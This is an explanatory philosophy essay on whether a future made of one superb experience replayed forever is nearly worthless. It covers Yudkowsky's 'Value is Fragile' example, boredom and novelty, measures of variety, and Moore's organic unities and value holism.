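# One best experience repeated forever: boredom, variety and organic unity

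## The example of one experience replayed forever

Value theory is the branch of philosophy that asks which things are good or bad, and what makes them so. One of its long-standing questions is whether a life, or a world, is exactly as good as the sum of the good and bad things in it. Philosophers mostly test their answers on small cases, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI), described one the size of the universe. In his January 2009 blog essay *Value is Fragile*, he imagined a mind that has almost all human values and lacks only boredom. This mind spends the rest of time, as far out as its influence can reach, "replaying a single highly optimized experience, over and over and over again." Many people judge such a future, here called a *replay future*, to be nearly worthless, although every moment in it is about as good as a moment can be.

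Yudkowsky was answering people who would let the future go its own way because they thought minds quite unlike human ones would find value in their own goals. He did not object to strange civilisations, but he argued that a future cut off from human values would probably be dull rather than strange and wonderful. The replay future is one of his illustrations, and like the others it keeps all of human value except one part.

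### A prediction, an evaluation and a view of worth

The passage runs together three claims, and a reader can accept any one of them while doubting the rest.

Yudkowsky predicts that a mind without boredom would repeat its one best experience forever. By boredom he means a desire not to do the same thing again and again, which is not quite the unpleasant feeling the word usually names. His prediction is about "expected utility maximizers", agents that score every possible outcome and choose the action with the highest average score, weighted by probability. He thinks most such agents would explore for as long as exploring was worthwhile, then repeat the best thing they had found.

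Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares develop this more fully in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligent AI. They start with a row of levers that give rewards, and too little time to pull them all. The best strategy is to try some levers, learn how much the rewards vary, and then pull one good lever until time runs out. A mind that controls a billion galaxies and wants only to eat cheesecake, the tastier the better, faces the same problem. It might spend a million years and one whole galaxy trying every plausible cheesecake, never the same one twice. Once the expected gain from further search had shrunk to almost nothing, it would turn the remaining galaxies into copies of the best one and eat those until the end of time. It would know that a human would find this tedious, but it would not care, and by its own standards it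 would not be making a mistake.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind without curiosity could still avoid ruts and learn what it needs to know, by estimating what a piece of information would be worth and seeking it when that justifies the effort. They call this the most likely outcome, but not a certain one. Their cheesecake example also explicitly assumes that the taste stays as good on the trillionth serving as on the first, and that the mind's preferences include no penalty for repetition. The prediction therefore depends on what the mind wants. Even if it turned out to be false, and every powerful mind kept seeking new experiences forever, the question of what a replay future would be worth would remain.

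In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky holds that losing any one of several dimensions of human value would leave the future "null", and boredom is his leading example. He calls such futures dull and pointless and says nobody would mourn their loss, but he does not call them horrible. His complaint is about what these futures lack, so a person could share it and still prefer the replay future to a universe of torture, or even to an empty one. He gives no separate argument that repetition makes a future worthless. He describes the repetition and expects the reader to agree, and most readers probably do.

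The passage is also part of Yudkowsky's larger view of what worth is. He says that telling an improvement on human morality from decay takes a criterion, which would be "physically represented in our brains, and our brains alone." This is his answer to readers who object that no superintelligence would be so mistaken as to want one experience forever. He holds that human boredom is a particular algorithm that evolution happened to produce, and that other minds have no reason to arrive at it.

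Yudkowsky's sentence about the criterion allows two readings. On the modest one, human brains are simply the only place where the information is stored. The multiplication table was once stored only there too, but seven times eight would still be fifty-six if every brain vanished. On the stronger reading, for a future to be worth something is for it to fit what those brains care about. Only the stronger reading conflicts with the view that a replay future is objectively poor. Someone who holds that view can accept Yudkowsky's evaluation and say that it would be correct whatever human brains contained. It is also possible to agree with him entirely about brains and suspect that the human recoil from repetition would fade on careful reflection.

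### Intrinsic value, and realism about value

Two distinctions help to keep these positions apart.

People value an aspirin because it stops a headache, so its value is *instrumental*, meaning it is good as a means to something else. But not everything can be good only as a means. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), Michael Zimmerman and Ben Bradley imagine someone who keeps asking why it is good to help others in need. One answer is that it meets their needs, which is good because it pleases them. If the questions continue, eventually the only answer left is that something just is good. That thing has *intrinsic* value, the value a thing has in itself, apart from what it leads to.

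In ordinary life variety is useful. A mixed diet keeps people healthy, and a new job teaches new skills. Variety would have no such uses in the replay future, so the question is whether variety or novelty is also good in itself. The American moral philosopher William Frankena included "adventure and novelty" in a long list of intrinsic goods, along with knowledge, friendship and freedom. Yudkowsky's own term is *terminal value*, meaning something that a mind wants for its own sake. The two terms are easy to confuse, but a terminal value is a fact about a mind that a psychologist could discover, while saying that something has intrinsic value is a claim about the thing itself.

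Whether those two can differ depends on realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone wants or feels. Suppose a man kicks a dog for fun. A realist thinks that this is bad, and that it would still be bad if the man and everyone who ever heard of it approved. Sharon Street, a philosopher who rejects realism, points out in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that a realist can admit that attitudes matter as part of what is being judged. The man's enjoyment, for example, is part of what makes the kick cruel. But the realist denies that the value of the whole episode depends on the stance that he or anyone else takes towards it.

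Anti-realists hold that all truths about value depend, in the end, on what valuing creatures care about. They can still say that a person is wrong about her own reasons. On one anti-realist view that Street describes, a person has a reason if she would judge that she has it once her judgements had been thought through and fitted together. Suppose a woman sees no reason to visit the dentist, though she hates pain and wants to keep her teeth. If she thought it through, she would conclude that she ought to go, so her own attitudes make her wrong about the dentist. An anti-realist can say the same of a person who cheerfully votes for a replay future without having thought about it.

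Realism does not imply that repetition is bad. A realist who is also a hedonist believes that pleasure is the only intrinsic good and pain the only intrinsic evil, and so should consider the replay future extremely good.

### What the replay future contains

Yudkowsky described the case in a single sentence that leaves many details open. For the case to test anything, those details must be filled in so that they rule out the easy explanations of why it seems so poor.

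Each moment, then, is excellent, and as good the billionth time as the first. The subject is never bored, weary or aware that something is off. If the sameness made the subject suffer, the suffering would explain the judgement, and there would be nothing left to discuss. In the basic version, the subject doesn't remember earlier replays, so memory can't dull the pleasure. No replay improves on the one before, so this is unlike the repetition people admire, such as a pianist getting better at a sonata by playing it every day for forty years.

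The experience also has to be real and conscious. *Value is Fragile* presents the replay case alongside two others that fail for different reasons. In one, a mind feels that it is making discoveries and helping friends while it does neither. In the other, a machine makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so it can't enjoy them. The first failure can easily occur in the replay case too. If the replayed experience is the thrill of proving a theorem, then from the second run onwards somebody has already proved it, and the thrill depends on a false belief. It is safer to choose an experience whose worth doesn't depend on coming first, such as hearing a superb piece of music, and to suppose that the listener has no opinion about whether it has happened before. But if the very best experiences are all discoveries and achievements, a replay future cannot contain them, which partly explains its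 poverty.

The case still comes in several variants, and an argument that works for one may fail for another.

*One subject or many copies.* In a blog post, *Duplicating the Universe* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, distinguishes two kinds of duplication. A single very long life can loop through the same pleasures, or an entire universe can run from beginning to end and then run again. One can object that the looping life is bad for the person who has it. That objection doesn't apply when the replays belong to a billion separate people who each hear the music once, because no one's life contains any repetition. If something is wrong in that case, it is wrong with the world as a whole. Yudkowsky's passage, in which one mind fills all the space it can reach, could describe either case.

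The example changes depending on whether the subject remembers earlier replays. Schwitzgebel's *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe* (2023) describes a goldfish with the thirty-second memory of popular legend. Every two minutes it completes a lap of a ring-shaped pool, meeting the same reeds and the same fellow goldfish with fresh delight. By stipulation, it sees, does and thinks exactly the same things on every lap. Any immortal may find such forgetting hard to avoid. Schwitzgebel's *The Immortal's Dilemma* (2015) suggests that an endless life seems to offer only "amnesic infinite repetition" or an endless series of experiences too alien to understand. A subject who does remember needs an unusual temperament to stay content, and the replays are no longer quite identical, since each new one comes with a longer past. If the memory is wiped, the difference between one forgetful subject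 and a series of copies becomes small, because so little connects one replay to the next.

If two replays match in every detail, some philosophers will doubt that there are two of them. Leibniz held that things that share all their properties are the same thing. Schwitzgebel avoids this problem by giving each run a unique tag, which also works here. A commenter on *Duplicating the Universe* felt that an exact copy of a world adds nothing, while a roughly similar world, with people acting a little differently, adds its full value. Schwitzgebel replied by asking how one minor difference could matter so much. Anyone who thinks that repetition destroys value needs to explain how similar two experiences must be for this to happen.

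### Why the case is puzzling

Suppose that one run of the experience is worth some positive amount *v*. The runs are alike in themselves, so it seems that each must be worth *v*. G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher whose work shaped the modern debate, held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties. If he was right, two moments that match from the inside cannot differ in intrinsic value merely because one of them comes later. Now add the values up, in the way that three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30 would seem to make a whole worth 60:

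*V* = *v* + *v* + … + *v* = *n* × *v*

Under what Schwitzgebel calls Linear Value, something worth *x* when it happens once is worth 2*x* when it happens twice. Counted this way, a future with a billion replays is worth a billion times as much as a future with one.

The problem gets worse when we compare the replay future with a varied future of the same length. The mind chose the replayed experience because nothing else scored higher, so no other experience is worth more than *v*, and most are worth less. If a billion different experiences are worth 0.8*v* on average, the varied future totals 800 million *v* and the replay future totals a billion *v*. Addition already fails to explain why people think so little of the replay future, and here it also ranks that future above the one nearly everyone would choose.

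At least one of these assumptions must be wrong. Perhaps the judgement is mistaken. People are poor at imagining a billion of anything, and they may picture themselves getting bored in the replay future even though the example rules boredom out. Perhaps Moore was wrong, and a later replay is worth less in itself though nothing inside it has changed. Or perhaps the value of the whole future is not the sum of the values of its replays.

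The addition assumes *value atomism*, the view that what a part adds to a whole depends only on the part. According to the rival view, *value holism*, a part's contribution can also depend on what else the whole contains. A holist can say that the first hearing of the music adds *v* and the later ones add nothing. The total is then *v*, a billionth of the earlier sum. That fits "almost nothing" rather well, without implying that any single moment is bad. Moore would call such a future an *organic unity*, a whole with an intrinsic value that differs from the sum of the intrinsic values of its parts.

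The judgement that a future of one experience replayed forever is nearly worthless may show that value is holistic. Even if it does, this could be a fact about value, which a mind content with its one experience has failed to grasp, or a fact about the creatures who find the prospect so bleak. A diner who orders soup, fish and a dessert does not want three soups, however good the soup is. Her preference is about the meal as a whole, and no one needs an objective truth about meals to explain it. Human preferences about the future could work the same way.

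## Boredom, the desire for novelty, and variety

A diner might turn down a second and third soup for several reasons. She may expect to be sick of soup by the last bowl. She may want to taste something new, even though another soup would please her just as much. Or she may think that three soups make a poor dinner, whoever eats it. At an ordinary dinner these reasons go together, and people use the word "boring" for all of them. In the replay future, one reason can apply without the others.

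### A feeling, a desire and a feature of the whole

Boredom is the unpleasant feeling that comes with sameness. The example rules out boredom for everyone in the replay future, so if that future is poor, boredom cannot be the reason. The thought of boredom might still explain why people judge it so harshly.

A desire for novelty is different from boredom. A reader who has just finished a novel she loved may pick up a different one because she wants something new, even if she isn't bored and would have enjoyed the first again just as much. The replay example leaves open whether its listener has such a desire. If he doesn't, he is missing nothing that he wants. But suppose he does, and each replay wipes his memory. Like Schwitzgebel's goldfish, he then meets the same thing with fresh delight, and he wrongly believes that he is getting what he wants. His desire goes unmet without causing him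 any displeasure. People who merely hear about the replay future may also want it to contain new things, and it frustrates their desire whatever the listener wants.

Variety is a property of a collection, and it doesn't depend on anyone wanting or noticing it. Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, observe that we can sensibly ask how diverse a frog and a human are together, but not how diverse a single frog is, unless we mean the things inside it, such as its gut microbes. Similarly, a billion performances of a symphony that match note for note have no variety among them, even though the symphony's bars vary a great deal.

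Every version of the example therefore lacks variety between replays. This is only a plausible explanation for what seems wrong with the replay future, since that future also lacks other things, such as growth and any kind of history.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher formerly at Oxford, distinguishes being bored from being boring in his book *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines technology that lets people edit their own minds. They could delete boredom, but that wouldn't stop their lives from being boring. His example is Peer, a character in Greg Egan's science fiction novel *Permutation City*, who has altered himself to love carving table legs. Peer has made 162,329 of them and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Yudkowsky quotes the same passage in his blog essay *Complex Novelty* (2008) and finds it utterly horrifying, even though Peer is happy. He thinks Peer might as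 well have rewired himself to enjoy tic-tac-toe.

Peer isn't a pure case of repetition, though. Yudkowsky objects partly that table legs are unworthy of a human-level intelligence, and that objection has little to do with how many Peer makes. Peer's life has also been unusually varied. Before the table legs, he proved new results in group theory, wrote over three hundred comic operas and spent sixty-seven years studying the brain, and software in his mind will eventually assign him another passion. The replay future avoids both complications because its one experience is superb and nothing ever replaces it.

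Bostrom also separates interest from enjoyment. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in its *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, quotes him as allowing that a few decades of study might use up what one person can find interesting in Shakespeare. The enjoyment of tea doesn't run out in that way, and the 162,330th cup may be worth as much as one drunk a century earlier. On this view, the replay future could get full marks for enjoyment and almost none for interest, so people who call it nearly worthless must think interest matters a great deal.

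A life is objectively boring, in roughly Bostrom's sense, if it doesn't merit interest, whether or not the person living it is interested. Calling a life objectively boring doesn't require realism about value. People made up the rules of chess, but a chess move can still be bad whatever the player thinks of it. An anti-realist can likewise say that Peer's life is boring by the standards humans hold.

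### Why breathing may repeat and a game level may not

Some repetition seems harmless. A person breathes hundreds of millions of times, and nobody thinks this makes life poorer. In his January 2009 blog essay *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky tries to say which repetitions matter. He lists boredom with sympathy and consciousness as the human qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's value. He proposes how boredom, in his sense of the word, ought to work in the long run. He suspects that the boredom people actually feel responds to cruder signals, such as predictability and effort.

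He sorts activities by level. The lowest level includes breathing, cell division and obeying the laws of physics. These make more interesting activities possible, but can be done in so few ways that nobody could avoid repeating them. The highest level includes activities like thinking, or forming beliefs from evidence. These stay the same for a whole lifetime, but they leave room for an immense number of different thoughts, and people identify with them. A physicist who got tired of learning from observation and decided to believe an anonymous message board instead would not have made her life more varied in any worthwhile way. Novelty matters at the levels in between. Playing the same stage of Super Mario Brothers forever is repetitive, even if the pixels are a slightly different colour each time.

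Even the top level could start to look monotonous. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess computer that enjoys every game as a fresh struggle until it gains the ability to watch its own program run. Then it sees the same routine rate positions and sort moves over and over. He admits to a small fear that understanding intelligence would do this to him, but he thinks a mind could reasonably ignore this kind of sameness. The same defence doesn't work for the replay future, because its repetition produces no variety, while the chess computer's routine still produces different games.

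One reader of the essay offered a simpler account, in which people don't tire of things they do only as a means. Nobody gets bored with jumping in Mario, because the point is to finish the level. This also explains why people don't tire of breathing, but it doesn't exempt the replay future from boredom, because there the experience is repeated for its own sake.

Another reader asked whether this was the human concept of boredom or only Yudkowsky's, since many people are happy to win the same way year after year. Others mentioned bowling, and people who play Mario Kart thousands of times. These people suggest that the desire for novelty varies a lot. But no two races of Mario Kart are quite the same, and its players also eat, sleep and talk to their friends, so they aren't evidence that anyone would choose to repeat one identical race forever.

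Yudkowsky's own test for novelty is whether there is still something to learn that earlier insights don't cover. In *Complex Novelty* he applies it to the Rubik's Cube. A beginner struggling with the cube discovers, among other things, that some sequences of moves swap a few pieces and leave the rest almost undisturbed. There is less to learn from a second scrambled cube, or a larger one, because the beginner has already learned the main lessons from the first. "Learning is fun, but it uses up fun," he writes. His test explains why recolouring the pixels doesn't help, and why noise is dull even if it never repeats. The online essay *god mode is boring* gives the example of a dial-up modem, whose sound varies a lot but has no pattern a listener can follow.

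Defined like this, novelty depends on who is learning. A listener who remembers learns nothing from the second replay, but if each replay wipes his memory, he learns as much from every replay as from the first. If a billion separate people solve their first Rubik's Cube in exactly the same way, the discovery is fully new to each of them, so their future is full of novelty for everyone in it. Anyone who still finds it poor must be objecting to the lack of variety across that future as a whole.

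### Which differences count

To measure variety, we need a standard for what counts as different, because any two experiences differ in some way, if only in when they happen, and are alike in some way, if only in being experiences. How fine this standard should be is the problem of *grain*. If the standard is too fine, a replay future in which one pixel changes each time counts as highly varied. If it is so coarse that every life amounts to being born, eating, sleeping and dying, most of human history counts as repetition.

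Baum and Owe start from a 2007 definition by Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher, that divides diversity into three components. *Variety*, in his narrower sense, is the number of categories. *Balance* is how evenly the items are spread across the categories, and *disparity* is how much the categories differ. A rodent and a frog are more disparate than a rodent and a marsupial, since rodents and marsupials are both mammals.

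The replay future has only one category, so it has nothing to balance and no differences between categories. Other dull futures fail for different reasons. The recoloured game level has as many categories as there are shades, and it can spread them evenly, but it has almost no disparity. The cheesecake lover that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, which searches one galaxy and fills the others with copies of the winner, has a vast number of categories but hardly any balance.

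One common way to combine the three components is to draw two items at random and ask how different they are on average. Let *pᵢ* be the share of the future that consists of experiences of kind *i*, and let *dᵢⱼ* be the difference between kinds *i* and *j* on a scale from 0 to 1. Then, adding over all pairs of kinds,

*D* = Σ *pᵢ* × *pⱼ* × *dᵢⱼ*

The replay future has a *D* of 0. A billion equally common shades that differ from one another by 0.001 have a *D* of about 0.001. If the cheesecake lover uses one galaxy in a billion for its search, *D* is at most about two in a billion, even if the cheesecakes from that search differ as much as any two things can. These scores match what most people would probably say. But a future that alternates forever between two utterly different experiences scores 0.5, half the highest possible score, though it seems hardly better than the replay future.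 Perhaps the formula should give more weight to the number of categories.

The formula also doesn't account for order. Playing each of a thousand pieces a million times in a row gives the same *D* as shuffling all those plays. Order matters a lot to people because interest recovers with time, as a commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* pointed out with the example of eating strawberries every six months. Another commenter wondered whether it was a mistake to value eating strawberries at all. Perhaps, in line with value holism, we should value the whole sequence of strawberries on Tuesday, blueberries on Wednesday and bananas on Thursday.

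No formula can supply the differences *dᵢⱼ*, and minds might disagree about them. Yudkowsky imagines aliens with a finer standard of sameness than ours, who find it refreshing to see a pixel in a new shade. Most of their civilisation would seem to humans to be doing one thing endlessly. Aliens with a coarser standard might look at one day in one human life and take no interest in the rest of us. Humans would find those aliens needlessly chaotic, because the aliens would never play a game long enough to get good at it.

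The length of the repeated unit raises the same difficulty. Suppose the replay future repeats an excellent life of eighty years instead of a piece of music. Two moments drawn at random will usually be very different, so *D* is high if we calculate it over moments, but it is zero if we calculate it over lives. Bostrom uses this sort of ambiguity when he asks how objectively boring life would be in a civilisation that could develop no further. He compares it to a kaleidoscope, whose patterns keep changing within fixed rules, so that it is the same at one level and endlessly new at others.

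According to the *Book Review*, Bostrom also suggests that people who ran out of new art could change what interests them and learn to appreciate ever finer distinctions. If that is a real remedy, a sufficiently sensitive mind could find worthwhile variety in the recoloured pixels. If it seems like cheating, some standards of difference must be better than others, though it is hard to say why.

The philosopher William MacAskill faces this problem in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft proposing that near-copies of an experience add less and less value. The theory requires a distance between any two kinds of experience, and MacAskill suggests comparing them by features such as emotional quality, complexity and what they represent. But he leaves open whether the distances reflect any independent notion of similarity, and for now he mostly treats them as mathematics that gives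 the results he wants. Defenders of the preference explanation have an easier task because they can base the standard on what people notice and care about, but they must then accept that the same future can be varied for one person and monotonous for another.

### Exploring without a taste for novelty

Some of Yudkowsky's critics think that every capable mind would come to share something like human boredom. They argue that an agent stuck doing the same thing misses better ways of reaching its goals, so boredom would be useful for almost any goal. Their argument relies on the trade-off between *exploration* (trying options of unknown worth) and *exploitation* (using the best option found so far).

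Suppose a traveller eats out every evening, and the best restaurant she has found scores 7. Any new restaurant has a one-in-five chance of scoring 9 and otherwise scores 5. The average is 5.8, so she can expect to lose 1.2 points tonight by trying one. If it turns out to be a 9, she gains 2 points on each of the *r* evenings she has left, so her expected gain is 0.4 × *r*. This exceeds 1.2 when she has more than three evenings left after tonight. With fewer than three, she should go back to the 7. Once she has found a 9, she should eat there every night, because no new place can be better. She has reason to explore even if she never feels bored, but after finding a 9 she would keep exploring only if she liked new restaurants for their own sake.

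Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* replies to the critics' argument in much the same way. A machine that wants only paperclips would search for better methods and then settle on one, just as the cheesecake lover does. He says human boredom is one way of exploring, but not the most efficient. People may have evolved to like novelty because it made them explore, but they now want it for its own sake, much as they enjoy sex even when they use birth control.

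The critics have a point about the early stages. A paperclip maker that had to master mining, computing and space travel might have an eventful history. If its surroundings kept changing, or if rivals kept inventing new methods, its knowledge would go stale and it would have to keep exploring. But this exploration is a search for better means to the same end, just as a gold miner who abandons an exhausted mine still wants gold. It also need not make anyone's experiences more varied, because a civilisation can leave the searching to machines that feel nothing. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who might all play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever discovered, over and over, while unconscious AIs look for a better one.

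### Could the judgement be a mistake?

People might recoil from the replay future for reasons that have nothing to do with its value. The most obvious reason is that they imagine living in it and feel bored on the listener's behalf. Forethought's draft contains the usual reply, that we can stipulate the boredom away and still prefer variety. This reply is not decisive, because people don't always manage to imagine the case as stipulated. The version with a billion separate listeners is a better test, since it contains no tedious life to imagine.

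Even then, the people judging the scene might be bored by it. *god mode is boring* compares a hundred thousand monks in perfect, permanent bliss with a galaxy of warring noble houses, where trillions of people, some of them slaves, have lives that are on average only slightly good. The essay predicts, without survey evidence, that most people would prefer the galaxy to exist, though they might not choose to live there. If that is right, they seem to be reacting partly like an audience that wants a good story, and the same could be true of people who dislike a billion identical concerts. But people can usually tell the difference between what is dull to look at and what is bad. Nobody thinks less of vaccination because vaccination records are tedious to read. Defenders of the replay future who attribute the judgement against it to boredom still have to explain why people fail to make that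 distinction there.

MacAskill compares two worlds of the same size. One contains a vast number of very different people, all of whom have very good lives. In the other, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in the first. The world of copies seems worse to him. A sceptic could answer that variety is good only because it helps people explore and learn, and that we have come to mistake it for something good in itself. MacAskill accepts that variety is often useful, but the world of copies still seems worse to him after he takes this into account.

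His report won't persuade the sceptic, who expects the liking for variety to outlast its usefulness, as a miser goes on loving money he will never spend. But the sceptic has only explained how people could come to overrate variety, and still has to show that they do. Friends are useful too, and few people conclude that friendship is good only for that reason.

The other explanation is that people favour variety as a hedge. They are unsure what is good, and a future with many kinds of experience is more likely to contain something of real value. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that only music matters and a 40 per cent chance that only friendship does. A future full of music is worth 1 if only music matters and 0 if only friendship does, so its expected value is 0.6. A future that is half music and half friendship is worth 0.5 either way. Hedging lowers the expected value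 here, so it makes sense only if she cares especially about avoiding a future worth nothing.

Hedging also requires much less variety than people seem to want. Someone torn between ten theories of what is good could cover them all with ten experiences, each repeated a hundred million times, and that future looks almost as bleak as one with a single repeated experience. MacAskill also imagines a wonderful moment, perhaps of falling in love, that never happens because a very slightly better moment fills the world instead. There is nothing to hedge against here, because we know that both moments are good and which is better, but he still feels that the world has lost something tremendous.

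Another possible explanation is that people can't feel large numbers. *Scope Insensitivity*, another of Yudkowsky's blog essays, reports a study in which three groups said how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People seem to picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil and decide how much to pay based on that image. Someone who thinks about a billion replays may likewise picture one and report the value of one. In that case, the sum in which each replay adds *v* would be right, and the judgement would come from failing to multiply.

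The difficulty of feeling large numbers can't be the whole explanation, because a billion different experiences are just as hard to feel as a billion identical ones, yet people don't dismiss a varied future as nearly worthless. Perhaps different experiences call up several pictures instead of one, so people count the kinds of experience and neglect the copies. But when people see the three figures for the birds side by side, they tend to recognise a mistake, whereas many of them can do the sum for the replay future and still stand by their judgement.

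They may not be justified in treating the two cases differently. A man who won't pay to see the same film a hundred times can say that he watches films for pleasure and the pleasure would fade, but in the replay future it never fades. When the replays belong to separate people, the two cases become very hard to tell apart. Those who correct themselves about the birds usually also think that saving a hundred strangers matters about a hundred times as much as saving one. If the strangers were exact copies of one another, with identical lives ahead of them, each would still have just as much to lose.

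## What an organic unity is

Suppose that each replay is as good for its listener as the one before, and that each copy of a person has as much to lose as any other. If the replay future is still impoverished, the flaw must lie in how the replays combine, rather than in any single replay. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore gave the classic account of how that could happen, and philosophers have refined or attacked it ever since.

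### Moore's principle

In the book's first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore warns against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. His example is a person's awareness of something beautiful. A beautiful object that nobody is aware of has little value, and many people would say none. Consciousness by itself has little value too, since people are conscious all day of things that hardly matter. But Moore thinks being conscious of a beautiful object is a great good. If the object and the consciousness are each worth 1 on their own, the two together might be worth 50.

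Two bad things can also make a whole much worse than their sum, and Moore thinks it possible that adding a bad thing could improve a good whole. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, finds this idea especially compelling for beauty, where an ugly patch of colour can improve a painting. The replay future would be a whole worth less than the sum of its good parts. Moore allows for such wholes in his last chapter, *The Ideal*, where he points out that the best possible world might leave out some good things, because a world with all of them could be worse.

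In the same chapter, Moore criticises philosophers who look only for "the best of single things" when they describe an ideal world. The mind in Yudkowsky's example does this. But Moore criticises them because two great goods together are often better than either alone, and simply adding their values gives the same result. To condemn the replay future, we have to compare two different goods with two instances of the better one.

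The principle was not entirely new. Franz Brentano had already proposed a principle of variety, and *Moore in the Middle* (2003) recounts that Hastings Rashdall, a philosopher of Moore's time, called Moore's principle a striking new way of stating "a very old truth". Moore was a realist about value, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005). But his principle is only about how values combine, and preferences can combine in the same way, as they do for the diner who doesn't want three soups.

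### The isolation test

Moore tests whether a thing has intrinsic value by imagining it existing entirely alone and asking whether its existence would be good. Money fails this test. The test also shows that people are wrong to conclude that pleasure supplies all the value of an enjoyment just because every enjoyment contains pleasure. Moore asks us to compare a certain amount of pleasure, existing by itself, with an enjoyment that contains the same amount. The enjoyment often seems much better, and sometimes much worse, so its other ingredients must also affect its value, even if they would be worth nothing on their own.

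When we apply the test to the replay future, a universe containing nothing but one performance of the music seems good, and one containing nothing but a billion performances seems hardly better, or perhaps worse. By Moore's principle these results don't conflict, because we can't work out the value of the billion performances together from the value of one alone.

The test cannot be carried out literally. Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, points out that nothing can exist in total isolation. A pleasure, for example, needs somebody to feel it and a time at which to happen. He prefers a version from the American philosopher Noah Lemos, in which we only think about the thing by itself. This helps with variety, because we can think about variety by itself even though no universe could contain it without containing various things.

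Moore also separates two values that a whole can have. The value it has *as a whole* arises only from the combination of its parts. The value it has *on the whole* is the total, once we add in whatever the parts are worth:

*value on the whole* = *sum of the values of the parts* + *value as a whole*

Moore's example, later in *The Ideal*, is punishment for its own sake. Suppose a crime is worth −10 and the pain of punishing the criminal is worth −4. They add up to −14, so the punishment seems to make things worse. But someone who believes in retribution thinks a punished crime is less bad than an unpunished one. If the combination is worth +6 as a whole, the total is −8, slightly better than −10. He saw no reason to think such a total could ever rise above zero.

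### Side effects, diminishing returns and unity in diversity

A couple who go to the same seaside town every summer might get tired of it. Alternating with the mountains would make each holiday better, but variety would be only a means to this, and the total value would still be the sum of the values of each holiday. Moore tells a means from a part by imagining that the laws of nature were different. If a pill kept every holiday fresh, the couple could do without the mountains and lose nothing. But if a varied set of holidays is better in itself, the pill can't replace the variety. The replay example in effect assumes such a pill, since the experience stays fresh for every listener.

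Heathwood reports that some critics explain alleged organic unities as side effects. They respond to the claim that a life of varied days is better than a life of identical ones by saying that sameness causes boredom, but the replay example rules out boredom.

Parts can depend on one another causally without forming an organic unity in Moore's sense. The heart and lungs keep each other working, which is partly why people call a body "organic". The parts of a painting do not keep one another in existence, but the painting's value may still depend on all of them.

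Diminishing enjoyment is also different from organic unity. If three bowls of soup give a diner 10, 6 and 2 units of enjoyment, the value of the meal is the ordinary sum, 18. In the replay future, the enjoyment never drops. Someone might instead propose that each experience stays equally good, but that the value of the whole grows more slowly than the sum, for example as its square root. A thousand replays worth 10 each would then be worth √10,000, or 100, instead of 10,000. This counts as an organic unity by Moore's definition. But a thousand *different* experiences worth 10 each would also be worth 100, so the square root reduces the value of monotonous and varied futures alike.

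Some philosophers use "organic unity" for the good a whole has when very different parts are closely connected. The more the parts differ and the more closely they are connected, the better the whole. In *Value Theory*, Hurka traces this use to Idealists such as Hegel and F. H. Bradley, and also cites Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). A good detective novel has a lot of organic unity, because the clues, lies and chance meetings all turn out to belong to one story. A telephone directory has little because its many different entries are barely connected, and a page that repeats one word lacks it because the parts are all the same.

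Moore's sense concerns only whether the value of a whole differs from the sum of the values of its parts. A punished crime can be an organic unity for him although it isn't especially rich or harmonious. But anyone who values unity in diversity can explain what is wrong with the replay future. Each performance of the symphony is a rich unity. Hurka notes that combining two such unities into a larger one creates additional value, but the replays never combine into anything larger. He doubts, though, that all goods are of this kind. Someone can organise a whole life around elaborate plans to hurt people, and a person in pain can be as unified as anyone else.

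### Why the judgement requires holism

Let A be hearing a superb symphony, B a swim in a warm sea, and C an evening with an old friend. Suppose each is worth 10. One future contains A three times, and another contains A, B and C once each. If a rule uses only the values of the parts, it must give both futures the same score, whether it adds the values, averages them or takes the lowest, because all three values are 10 in both cases. A rule can rank A-B-C above A-A-A only if it also uses something other than the values of the parts.

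Chappell (2011), in *Value Holism*, considers whether atomists could avoid the problem by transforming the values before adding them, for example by taking their square roots. An experience worth 10 would then count for about 3.2, while two experiences worth 5 each would together count for about 4.5, so it would be better to spread a fixed amount of value over more parts. But if each experience is worth 10, A-A-A and A-B-C still have the same total, about 9.5. Chappell thinks no such transformation can help, because the importance of a good like having a child may depend on whether you already have a similar good in your life.

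An atomist might answer that the symphony simply adds less to a future than the swim does, even though the two are equally good in themselves. This would put A-B above A-A. It can't put A-B above both A-A and B-B, however. Let *a* be what each hearing of the symphony adds, and *b* what each swim adds. If A-B is better than A-A, then

*a* + *b* > 2*a*, so *b* > *a*.

If A-B is also better than B-B, then

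*a* + *b* > 2*b*, so *a* > *b*.

They can't both be true. The same reasoning works for any number of parts, because a mixture never adds more value than the same number of copies of the part that adds the most. Atomists must therefore accept that for every varied future, some replay future of the same length is at least as good. Anyone who believes that some varied future is better than every replay future of the same length must be a holist.

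An atomist can still reject the judgement, as a hedonist would. But to apply a rule that favours variety, we have to compare the parts with one another, whatever standard of likeness we choose.

### Two kinds of holism

Atomism combines two claims, and a holist can reject either. *Invariabilism* is the claim that a thing has the same intrinsic value wherever it occurs. *Additivism* is the claim that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. In *Are there organic unities?* (2003), the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy contrasts his view with Moore's. Moore keeps invariabilism and gives up additivism, while Dancy gives up invariabilism and lets a thing's intrinsic value change with its context.

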